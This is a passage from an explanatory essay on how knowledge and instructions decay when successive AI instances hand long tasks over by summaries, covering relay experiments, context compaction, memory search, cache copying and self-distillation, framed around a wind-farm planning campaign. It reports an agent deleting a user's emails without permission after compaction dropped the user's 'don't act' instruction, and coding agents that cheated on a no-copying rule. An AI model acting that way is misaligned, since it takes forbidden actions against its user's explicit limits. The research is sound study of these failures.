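P(d | h) is the probability of receiving data d if hypothesis h is true, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. P(h | d) is how likely the learner considers h after seeing d. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches the prior probability P(h), whatever the first learner saw. This happens because the prior affects every learner's conclusion, while only the first learner sees the original evidence.

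Suppose the residents' lawyer is serious about his latest threat to go to court, and the instance dealing with him knows this. Without other information, its successors assume that 80 percent of such threats are bluffs. Each note has a 90 percent chance of conveying its writer's opinion correctly. The first successor would then have a 63 percent chance of believing the threat is serious, the second 43 percent and the fifth 23 percent. An instance with no note would have a 20 percent chance.

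Experiments with people have confirmed the drift towards the prior. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had each person learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the first person saw, later answers tended towards relationships that people find natural, such as a rising straight line. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports a similar drift when AI systems repeatedly turn pictures into text and back.

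The assumption that all learners share a prior is more realistic for a relay of AI instances than for people. If every instance runs on the same model, they all share the same biases, and none of them is likely to correct the drift in the notes. Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic, most importantly that learners never see anything for themselves. The message also doesn't drift if each learner copies it perfectly, and learners who always choose the most likely hypothesis depend more on the amount and accuracy of the information they receive.

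### A conclusion and a little fresh evidence

Each instance in a relay has evidence from its own session as well as a note from the previous instance. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) studies this mixture and cites earlier work by Beppu and Griffiths. They found that chains of people did no better than a lone learner when each person passed on examples that the next could not tell apart from real observations. When each person passed on a complete set of beliefs, including how likely each possibility was, the chains eventually found the truth. In theory, passing on such beliefs is as good as passing on all the evidence.

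Whalen and colleagues tested an intermediate case. Their participants had to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets". Each person watched a machine test two, four or six of the blocks. The machine's light came on 90 percent of the time for a blicket and 10 percent of the time for any other block. Everyone except the first person in a chain also saw the previous person's answer for all eight blocks, but not that person's reasons or certainty.

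When people saw only two or four tests, their accuracy generally improved over the first few generations and then levelled off, at a point that depended on how hard the rule was and how many tests each person saw. With the hardest rule and two tests each, people did no better than chance on the blocks they had not seen tested, even though each chain had 30 people. The people in a chain had seen plenty of evidence between them, but they passed on very little of it in their conclusions.

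A note that describes the lawyer's threats only as "bluffs" is like one of these answers, while "probably bluffs, judging by two threats" comes closer to conveying the writer's full beliefs.

### Players with two lives

People have also built up knowledge through chains of written messages. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues put 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple, unfamiliar video games with two lives in each, then left a message for the next player. The previous message was already in the text box, so a player could edit it, add to it or leave it alone. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

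The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player, after roughly the same number of lives. Games that took lone players a long time to learn also took the chains a long time.

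The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Players who did well edited them the most. Those who struggled often passed them on largely unchanged, so the next player still had the earlier advice and the chain could recover quickly. Statements about how the game worked or what to do were associated with better results for the next player, while descriptions of a player's own experiences or ignorance had no clear benefit.

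Tessler and colleagues caution that being able to edit the message may have prevented the loss of knowledge, and that players who had to write a new message each time might have done worse. The comparison with lone players is also inexact, because they came from an earlier study with different recruitment and pay, and people with unlimited lives may take more risks. Each successor also faced the same levels as its predecessor, so players could pass on a route that worked without explaining why it worked.

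### Worlds with hidden rules

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, adapted this experiment for AI. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds whose rules a player has to discover. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has first made one other move. If the player takes too long, everything stops. The player wins by completing four operations. The screen doesn't explain any of this, including the goal.

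A life ends when the player wins, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the game. The score is the number of marks the player earned, from 0 to 5. Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and consecutive lives use different versions. A successor can therefore use a rule from the note, but a list of winning moves is almost useless.

For each world, Liu also wrote a note of at most 300 characters, about 50 words, that gives the rules. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest of the six models in the study, won 95.8 percent of lives with these notes and 0.6 percent without them. Any instance that worked out the rules could therefore have fitted them into a note that its successor could have used.

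The experiment compares six conditions. A record contains everything that appeared on the screen during a life and every action the player took, but not the player's reasoning.

| Condition | What the player starts each life with | What the writer of each note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo (S) | Nothing | No notes |
| Relay (R) | The latest note | The previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay (C) | The latest note | The records of all lives so far |
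| Record relay (F) | The records of all earlier lives | No notes |
| Memory (M) | Everything so far, because one instance plays all eight lives | No notes |
| Oracle (O) | Liu's own note | No notes |

In the three relay conditions, a new instance plays each of the eight lives, and notes can't exceed 300 characters. Liu averaged the scores over lives five to eight, after players had time to learn.

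| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of learning lost in the relay | Lives alone that match eight in the relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
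| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

Every model learned less in the relay than alone. For four of the six models, the eighth instance in a relay did about as well as a single instance in its fourth life. But the relays were still improving in the eighth life, so on average they learned more slowly but didn't stop learning.

People in Tessler and colleagues' chains kept pace with lone players. Liu suggests the AI relays fell behind partly because each successor faced a new version of the world and many of the rules take more than one life to discover. The human players could also write more than 300 characters. Nobody has yet tested people on Liu's worlds.

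### Where the loss comes from

A relay differs from a single instance in that the player changes, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer works from the previous note. Liu separated these effects by splitting the total loss, M − R, into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first part is the loss from changing the player, since both conditions keep the full record. The second is the loss from replacing the record with a short note. The third is the loss from writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record. F and C cancel out when the parts are added, so the parts always sum to the total.

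For the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, the scores were 1.65 in the relay (R), 3.47 in the compaction relay (C), 4.29 in the record relay (F) and 4.24 with memory (M):

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the player made almost no difference to the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, or 70 percent of the total loss. That share was 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra but only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because Terra also wrote poor notes when it could read the full record.

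These percentages may be somewhat too high. Liu picked the ten worlds for each model where the gap between memory and relay was largest, and some of that gap was probably bad luck in the relay. Across all 56 worlds, where this problem doesn't arise, access to the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering about 60 percent of the 0.64 marks it had lost. The estimate for changing the player is imprecise because it comes from only ten worlds, and the true effect for GPT-6.1 Sol could be half a mark in either direction.

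### Better instructions or better access

If the notes were poor because the writers were careless or disorganised, clearer instructions should have improved them. Liu tried several, again on GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds:

| How the instance writes the note | 300 characters | 600 characters | 1,500 characters | 3,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
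| Revise the inherited note | 1.98 | – | – | – |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Mark what it has verified and record what it can't explain | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Ordinary request, with access to the full record | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

The instruction to revise the inherited note raised scores a little, but the other two instructions lowered them slightly. Access to the record doubled the score at the same length and with the same request.

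Liu explains that many rules become visible only when an instance compares several lives. In the first life, a player may see a lamp blink just before everything stops. In the third, the lamp blinks and nothing happens, because one of the dials is in a different position. Comparing the two lives would reveal the rule, which is tacit only in the sense that nobody has worked it out yet. In a relay, though, the first writer probably left out the dial because it had no reason to think it mattered. The third writer then can't make the comparison, so no instruction can get it to report one.

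A longer note helps because it has room for observations that the writer doesn't understand. At 1,500 characters, or about 250 words, the ordinary relay scored 3.83, fairly close to the single instance's 4.24. Most real handoff notes are longer than 300 characters, so the large loss at that length may exaggerate the problem. But a life in these worlds lasts only 13 to 60 moves, and 250 words can describe a good part of it, but much less of a 150,000-token session with phone calls, letters and drafts.

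The wind-farm relay could miss the pattern in the lawyer's two threats for the same reason. The instance in session 31 might omit the offer of a site visit from its note because arranging one was routine. The instance in session 88 would then need the log to see how the first threat ended.

### Stronger models lose on harder worlds

A relay loses little when one life is enough to work out a world, because the note only has to give the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds it could solve within two lives with its memory intact, 0.62 on the 20 that took three or four lives, and 1.01 on the 23 that took longer or that it never solved.

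In a relay, each model lost the most on the worlds it could only just learn. Worlds in which a player has to work out what a machine's indicators mean were too hard for the four weaker models even with memory, so they had little to lose there and lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks. They lost more on easier kinds of world. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra lost 2.23 and 1.20 marks on the machine worlds but hardly anything on most of the easier kinds.

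Liu concludes that stronger models still lose knowledge at handover, but in harder worlds. That is true if people keep giving stronger models harder work. If the work stays the same, a model that learns it in one session should have little trouble handing it over. The two strongest models did lose the smallest shares of what they had learned.

Better models will help less in a campaign if the evidence is spread over time, as with the lawyer's two threats.

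### What the notes contained

Because Liu knew the rules of every world, another model could check the notes for each of 323 facts about things such as goals, dangers, quantities and the order of steps. GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes contained 30 percent of the facts after the first life and 50 percent after the fifth, and did not improve after that. In the machine worlds, its late notes contained only 17 percent.

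The notes rarely lost facts once an instance had recorded them. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 89 percent of the correct facts in one note were also correct in the next. But only 14 percent of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next. In a comparison on 12 worlds, late notes contained 47 percent of the facts when the writer could read the full record and 24 percent in the ordinary relay.

On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, only 16 percent of the claims in its late notes were true rules and 18 percent were false. The other 65 percent only described something that had happened in one life, which is all an instance can report when it hasn't found the rule. On ten worlds without a loss, 44 percent of the claims were true rules.

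Only 6 percent of the facts in the late notes were wrong, but the next instance repeated a wrong fact 60 percent of the time and corrected it 16 percent of the time. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains how a guess can come to be treated as fact. An agent may be unsure between several possibilities, but it has to pick one to act. It passes on its choice without mentioning its doubt, and the next agent builds on it. In the lorry negotiations, for example, the engineer's "noted" might become "the engineer has no objection" in session 151 and "agreed with highways" in session 160.

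*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 35 failed runs in which an agent had worked from a summary. In 29, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Successful agents presumably act on their summaries too, so this doesn't prove that the summaries were to blame. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original history, and deleting any that the history doesn't support, before the agent sees the summary. This would catch "agreed with highways" if somebody had kept the engineer's email.

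### How far Liu's results reach

Liu's worlds are small and artificial, and they don't change or react to the player as a planning officer or a lawyer would. Liu claims only that researchers can measure the parts of the loss and that writing notes from notes accounted for a large part of it in these models, not that the loss would be the same size in real work. Liu is the sole author, tested models from only two providers, and has not published the code. Only three models played the record relay, each on ten worlds.

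The controls are nevertheless unusually good. Every condition with several lives used the same versions of each world in the same order, and the compaction relay differed from the ordinary relay only in what the writer could read. The difference in their results very probably comes from access to the record. It is not known whether that difference would be as large with a two-page note and a real opponent.

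### Instructions that fade away

In Liu's relay, correct facts usually survived, perhaps because each player needed them to win. An instruction that isn't needed to finish the task may be less likely to survive. Salle and colleagues tested this with coding agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no basing their version on the original's code. The rules appeared only once, in the first message, and the summary instructions told the agents to keep any constraints that still applied.

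On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary had dropped a rule, nothing in the later context restated it. Some of the increase may come from differences between models, because models that summarised most often also tended to drop more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

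More rounds of compaction made no clear difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks, so someone who looked only at the finished work wouldn't have noticed the missing rules. Salle and colleagues did not find that forgetting the rules made the agents cheat, and the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

*Lost in Context Compaction* found a more direct effect on behaviour. A user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, the user told it to continue without giving permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30.

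Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore caused much of the damage, but this model sometimes ignored the instruction even when it was present. Stronger models might lose the instruction less often and follow it more reliably.

Instructions were more likely to survive in shorter contexts and when the user gave them shortly before the compaction. A campaign will probably meet neither condition, because it produces long contexts and its director may set the most important limits in the first week. Marking an instruction as important or repeating it helped, but not enough to make its survival reliable.

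Keeping instructions out of the summary worked much better. A small model read each of the user's messages, copied any lasting instructions into a separate list, and added this list to the context after compaction. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the instructions, while the summaries alone contained 1 to 12 percent. When the researchers asked the main model to choose between following and breaking an instruction, it chose to follow it at least 93 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent.

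The experiment involved only one compaction, but a list should stay intact over many handoffs because no instance has to rewrite it. The director's ban on writing to councillors at home could stay on the list word for word from March until the vote, although someone would have to remove it if she changed her mind. The quarry owner's refusal would not be on the list, because it came from an outsider and isn't an instruction.

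Repeated summaries can also lose facts like the refusal. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression first removes exact numbers, unusual cases and exceptions, and keeps the broader pattern. After 50 notes, "lorries only between half past nine and three, because of the school" could easily have become "deliveries restricted to daytime". An instance that relied on this version might book a lorry for half past eight, when the children are walking to school.

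## Passing on the full record, or the experienced instance itself

An instance about to book a lorry for half past eight could avoid the mistake by looking up what the planning officer originally agreed to, instead of trusting the fiftieth note about it. The wind-farm company can preserve the original experience without a summary in three ways. It can keep the full record for successors to search, copy the context of an instance that was there, or train the model on the campaign so that every new instance starts with the experience. Human organisations keep archives too, but they can't duplicate an experienced employee or train her memories into a recruit.

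### Searching the full record

In Liu's small worlds, a new player with the full record did about as well as one that had played from the start. Those records were short enough to read in full, but the wind-farm record is about 30 million tokens long, so a successor first has to find the relevant parts. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems can do this with records of about 25 million and 115 million tokens.

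The records come from AI agents working on customised versions of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and ServiceNow, a program that companies use for internal requests. Each log shows the pages an agent saw and the actions it took. The smaller record contains 100 logs and the larger about 500, roughly half of them from failed attempts. Wu and colleagues wrote 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer, such as what a form contains, what happens after a click, how to do a common task, or which recurring problems to avoid. Some questions contain a false assumption that the system has to detect. Leading models given only the questions got at most 14 percent right.

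A memory system takes in the logs one by one. When a question arrives, it selects up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, which a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, uses to answer. Wu and colleagues designed two such systems. In AgentRunbook-R, a model describes in advance what changed at each step of a log and writes notes on useful procedures and pitfalls. The system stores these texts with excerpts from the log and later retrieves the entries closest in meaning to its search queries. AgentRunbook-C saves the logs as files. When a question arrives, a coding agent searches the files using written instructions, an overview of the logs and a tool for opening particular steps.

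| Memory system | Correct, 25 million tokens | Correct, 115 million tokens | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Ordinary search of excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| Ordinary search of excerpts and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without extra help | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 |

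AgentRunbook-C averaged 72.5 percent over the two records, against 48.5 percent for the best ordinary search. Part of this gap may come from the models, because the coding agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and the other systems on Qwen3.5-9B, which did somewhat worse when both models had the right logs. AgentRunbook-C lost only about 5 points when the record became more than four times as long, which is encouraging for long campaigns.

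Wu and colleagues also tested AgentRunbook-R with parts removed. On the larger record, its score fell from 57.0 to 49.9 percent without the notes and to 33.5 percent without the excerpts, so the notes were useful but a poor substitute for the original material.

The most accurate system is slow, taking about two minutes per query. The instance that prepares for the committee meeting could run 20 queries on the record one after another in about 40 minutes. But during a call with the planning officer, it can't ask her to wait two minutes each time she mentions something unfamiliar.

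### Pitfalls in plain sight

Wu and colleagues tested whether several models could recognise recurring local problems from an inexperienced worker's message and screenshot. They gave the models the logs that contained the answers, so the models didn't have to search for them. The models still answered only 31 to 52 percent of these questions correctly, depending on the model and the form in which it received the logs. Codex, which could explore the logs as files, scored 52 percent on these questions and 99 percent on questions about page contents.

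This is probably because a page's contents can be read directly, while recognizing a pitfall requires connecting something the agent did with something that went wrong later. The wind-farm record might contain an official survey, a curt reply from the ecologist and, three weeks later, an unhelpful comment to the committee. A search for "ecologist" would find all three, but the successor would still have to work out that the trouble began when nobody sent an informal draft.

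The models in this part of the test were small, and stronger ones may be better at seeing such connections. The test also supplied the questions, whereas a successor in a campaign has to think of them.

### An exam in connected jobs

It is easier to test whether an agent can answer questions about past work than whether it can use that work in new work. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tries to test the use of past work, with 120 tasks written by more than 50 experts in fields such as finance, law and engineering. Each task is a ladder of five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of a processor design. It lists the fixes that appeared in later versions, uses the list to explain a faulty counter, and adapts a fix to the old design. It then has to get the patched design through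 a security review and write a notice for customers. The models' weights stay fixed, but their harnesses can keep notes and skills throughout the exam.

The best system was Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. With feedback and a second try after each failure, it passed 47.7 percent of the 600 assignments and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. That percentage understates its success on the assignments it attempted, because once an agent fails an assignment, all the later ones in that ladder count as failures. The published pass rates imply that Claude Code attempted 378 assignments and passed 286, about three-quarters. The standard was also high, since an assignment had 27 criteria on average and a submission had to meet every one.

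These results don't show how much memory helped. An agent that fails the third assignment may have forgotten something from the first, or the third may be harder. The exam's designers compared a run with one try per assignment to a run with feedback and a second try, which measures how much feedback and revision help. They acknowledge that measuring retained knowledge would require a matched run with the harness reset to its initial state before each task. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in their simulated workplaces, where saved files roughly tripled the strongest models' scores.

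The choice of harness did matter a great deal in the exam. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28 percent of assignments in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 17 percent in another called OpenClaw. Better memory may explain some of this difference, but a harness also controls how a model uses its tools and what information it receives at each step.

### Copying an experienced instance

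A successor has to search because it starts with an almost empty context. A developer could instead start it from the state where an experienced instance stopped.

Most of that state is in the key-value cache. As a language model reads, many of its layers calculate two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information that later tokens can use. The model stores both so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token it writes. If a developer saves the cache and loads it later, the instance can carry on where it stopped. Loading it twice produces two instances with the same experience.

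Since the same model could get to nearly the same state by rereading the text, the main advantage of a cache is speed, especially when several copies need the same background. *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) compares the time for k branches that share a text of length L:

each branch reads the text: k × R(L)

all branches share one cache: R(L) + k × W

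R(L) is the time to process the shared text, and W is the time each branch needs to write its own continuation. The first formula leaves out W, which is the same in both cases. When the shared text is long, reading it usually takes far longer than writing a continuation, so ten branches from one cache can take little more time than one.

Coding agents already use branching. In Codex, a subagent can start with a copy of its parent's history and work independently. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) adds a way to keep the shared cache for as long as either agent needs it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes branching an agent's files and running programs as well. Several branches can then try different solutions, and the system keeps the changes from the first to succeed and discards the others.

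In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagined whole companies that work like this. Google, for example, could have a million AI copies of its best engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." A firm could also copy an entire team whose members work well together. People spend years teaching their successors because they can't copy what is in their brains, and AI firms would not have this limit. Patel was writing about future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he was only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would work.

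The argument is convincing for knowledge that an instance holds in its context. A copy of the instance from session 150 would know about the school, the quarry and the engineer's doubtful "noted" without anyone having to predict that they would matter. It would also have any feel for the officer's way of writing that its predecessor had acquired but couldn't describe.

### What a copy lacks

The copy also inherits a context window that is already partly full. If each session adds 150,000 tokens, a million-token window fills during the seventh session, a little over a week into the eight-month campaign. After that, the system has to drop or compress some of the contents, so later copies no longer have the whole experience.

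Storage is another constraint. Patel puts the cache for Llama 3 70B, an older open model, at 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the cache for one 150,000-token session would take up 48 gigabytes, and the cache for the whole campaign would take up 9.6 terabytes if any model could read that much at once. The campaign's text would need only about 120 megabytes. Some newer models store much less. The model in *Octopus* (2026) uses full attention, which requires a cache that grows with the text, in only 8 of its 32 layers.

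A different model also can't use a cache, because the numbers have meaning only for the network that produced them. If the company switched models in month four, the new model would have to read the text.

Copies start out identical but soon know different things. If one copy deals with the lawyer while another talks to the planning officer, neither knows what the other has heard. Patel expected AI firms to merge what their copies had learned, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." *Octopus* tests a small step in this direction by sharing part of one branch's cache with another. This saves time and memory but passes on slightly less information than the full text would. The second branch kept 92 percent of the benefit of reading the text, measured by the probability it gave to the right answers.

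Branching an agent doesn't branch the people outside the system. A coding agent can try three repairs and keep the best one. But if a copy of the wind-farm system tries out a threat on the lawyer, he will remember it after the company deletes the copy.

### Training the experience into the weights

If the company could train the campaign into the model's weights, every later instance would start with the experience and still have an empty context window. The simplest method is to train the model to reproduce the record. Patel objects in the 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people get better at their jobs by picking out a handful of useful insights, not by memorising a transcript of every day.

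Self-distillation tries to do something similar. It trains a model to behave without the record as it would behave with it. The same model plays two roles, a teacher that has the record in its context and a student that doesn't. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

D( p_teacher(y | x, c) ‖ p_student(y | x) )

Here x is the situation, c is the record of past experience and y is a possible response. Each p gives the probabilities of the responses, and D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

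Suppose the company has finished a new noise report. The teacher has read that the planning officer likes a phone call first, so it gives a call the highest probability as the next step. Before training, the student would send the report straight away. After enough training, it suggests calling her, even though its context doesn't mention her preference.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, tried this with 749 programming tasks and six text-based adventure games. A model attempted each task or game several times and could see its earlier attempts. Gou and colleagues then compared ways of keeping what it had learned:

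| What the model had | Programming tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in its context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Weights trained to reproduce the attempts | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Weights trained by self-distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Self-distillation preserved about 65 percent of the benefit in programming and 93 percent in the games, while training on the attempts themselves achieved almost nothing. The gains could also build up. In another experiment with six games, the model played and trained for five rounds, losing its earlier context after each one, and its average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0.

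The method needs no new attempts once the experience has been collected, which would suit a campaign that nobody can repeat. The teacher goes through the recorded attempts and decides at each point what it would do next, given everything it has since learned. The student trains on those decisions. In the wind-farm case, the teacher could reconsider a letter from March in light of the lawyer's reply in April.

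### Familiar places, new tasks

The high scores come from tasks the model had already worked on, where the share it solved rose from 5.3 to 51.4 percent. On 494 new programming tasks, training raised the share from 4.6 to 8.8 percent, a much smaller improvement.

The model's success rate rose about as much on new tasks with unfamiliar code (4.2 points) as on new tasks involving code or software libraries from its earlier experience (4.3 points). The training evidently improved its general programming and taught it how to solve particular tasks, but there is little sign that it learned things about a codebase that helped with new kinds of work there. A campaign needs that kind of learning, because the officer and the committee stay the same while the questions they raise keep changing.

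Separate facts may be easier to train into a model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia articles it had never seen, about natural disasters of 2025. The articles contained about 200,000 tokens, a little more than one session of the wind-farm campaign. After self-distillation, the model answered 89 percent of questions with every detail right. A copy that had not been trained on the articles but could read the correct one for each question scored 91 percent, and a model trained to reproduce the articles scored 9 percent.

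The trained model also answered 98 percent of questions that relied on the facts without referring to them directly, such as which countries needed international aid that year. The clerk's 21-day rule and the officer's dislike of late changes might transfer just as well. But the researchers had to generate questions and answers about the articles, and these came to about five times as much text as the articles themselves. A fact that nobody thought to ask about might not get into the weights.

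### Forgetting, and behaviour the model never tries

New training can also overwrite what a model already knows, because a neural network spreads its knowledge over weights that serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, then software tool use, then medical reasoning. With ordinary training, its performance in each subject dropped as soon as it moved on to the next, whereas with self-distillation it stayed good at all three. This seems to be because the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them, which keeps the training close to what the model already does. The method still caused some forgetting and used about 2.5 times as much computation. It also relied on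 expert demonstrations, which don't exist for dealing with this particular planning officer.

Training a student on its own attempts protects old abilities but makes new behaviour harder to learn. When Gou and colleagues let the student generate the attempts in two of the games, it kept only 9.1 and 0.4 percent of the benefit of experience. When the teacher generated them, the student kept 97 and 98 percent. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in mathematics. On problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128, training on its own attempts barely helped. Similarly, a student that always emails the planning officer gets little practice in what to say on the phone.

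As a compromise, Hao and colleagues propose that the teacher rewrite only the stretch where the student went wrong. This outperformed the other methods they tried in mathematics, programming, simulated online shopping and household tasks. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that how far a model moved from its original behaviour depended much more on whether the teacher saw a demonstration, feedback or a rephrasing than on who had produced that material.

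A developer can also use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and reports that each set takes only as much storage as a short phone video. The wind-farm company could keep one set for the campaign and remove it after the vote. However, the method works best for small changes, and the contents are still hard to edit. If the planning officer retires, finding what the weights store about her would be much harder than deleting a line about her from a file.

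### Longer contexts or changed weights

Some researchers doubt that models need to learn through their weights. Patel sets out their case in his 2026 essay before arguing against it. AI companies are training models on huge numbers of tasks with checkable results, hoping that this produces a general ability to learn within a session. Employees may need six months to become productive, but a model could keep six months of experience in a large enough context window.

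The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Transformer, expects that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. More modestly, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people could do far more with tools to preserve what a model learns in a session, such as a user's writing style. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's earlier essay with the saxophone lesson, he adds that Patel had no reason yet to do that much work.

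Patel's main objection is that a cache can't keep growing. The weights of Llama 3 70B hold only about 0.075 bits per training token, about 35 million times less than its cache stores per token. He thinks this compression helps a model to generalise. As an analogy, he mentions people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but have trouble with abstractions and metaphors.

The storage problem is real, but the experiments offer little evidence that compression improves understanding. The models that Gou and Shenfeld and their colleagues tested did better with the material in their context than after distillation. Both tests mostly test recall, so compression might still help with new problems, but the gain from distillation on the new programming tasks was small.

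The campaign's record is far too long for a current context window, and even if it fitted, the model would use it less reliably because of context rot. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this loss of accuracy may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then let people use it with long ones. If so, training on longer contexts would help, but Patel suspects that skills from short tasks may not carry over to projects lasting months.

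Patel's examples are winning a court case and winning an election. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the software, but nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. A model therefore has to learn such work from very little experience, and he acknowledges that this is also the weak point of training the weights. The successful systems that learn from use have needed enormous amounts of similar data. One that suggests code edits learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same aim of predicting which edits programmers will accept.

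Patel hopes that self-distillation can get more out of scarce data because the teacher corrects every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give a single score for a whole attempt. He also suggests "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its work and practises in it. He considers this much more speculative, since a planning committee would be far harder to simulate accurately than a game of Go.

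He thinks that by the end of 2027 an AI might work with someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and then have the week's lessons distilled into its weights. The wind-farm company's director would give about 35 of these verdicts over eight months, most of them before she knew whether that week's letters had worked. An instance that had misread the lawyer would pass its mistake on to every later instance, and the mistake would be harder to trace in the weights than in a note.

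For a single campaign, a searchable record looks like the better choice for now. A successor can check it against the original letters, it survives a change of model, and it can be useful with only one good example. Training makes more sense for lessons that recur across many campaigns, such as how to run a first meeting with a planning office. Patel expects models to learn from all their users in this way. If they do, something the planning officer said in confidence could end up in the model that the residents' lawyer uses, unless the wind-farm company's data is kept separate.

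## Whether a months-long campaign needs one long-lived agent

Even with a good way to search old sessions, the wind-farm company has to decide whether a relay can run the campaign at all. The case for using one agent from the first session to the vote has five steps:

1. A long campaign depends on situational knowledge, such as what this planning officer means by "might need another look".
2. Nobody writes much of that knowledge down.
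3. A successor receives only text.
4. The losses build up over many handoffs.
5. Therefore a chain of short-lived instances can't run such a campaign, however capable each one is.

Patel's saxophone lesson contains most of this argument, but every step has its critics.

### Dividing up the work

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that long projects need so much shared knowledge. He writes that even projects that take people more than a year "can almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context", and gives the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Three years later, Claude agents wrote the computer-checked version of that proof by dividing the work in a similar way.

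But those agents had a published proof to divide up. Someone still looking for a proof must first find the right way to divide the problem, which can be the hardest part. A campaign contains both kinds of work. An instance can write the noise statement without knowing anything about the residents' lawyer, but it needs to know how his earlier threats ended to judge the latest one.

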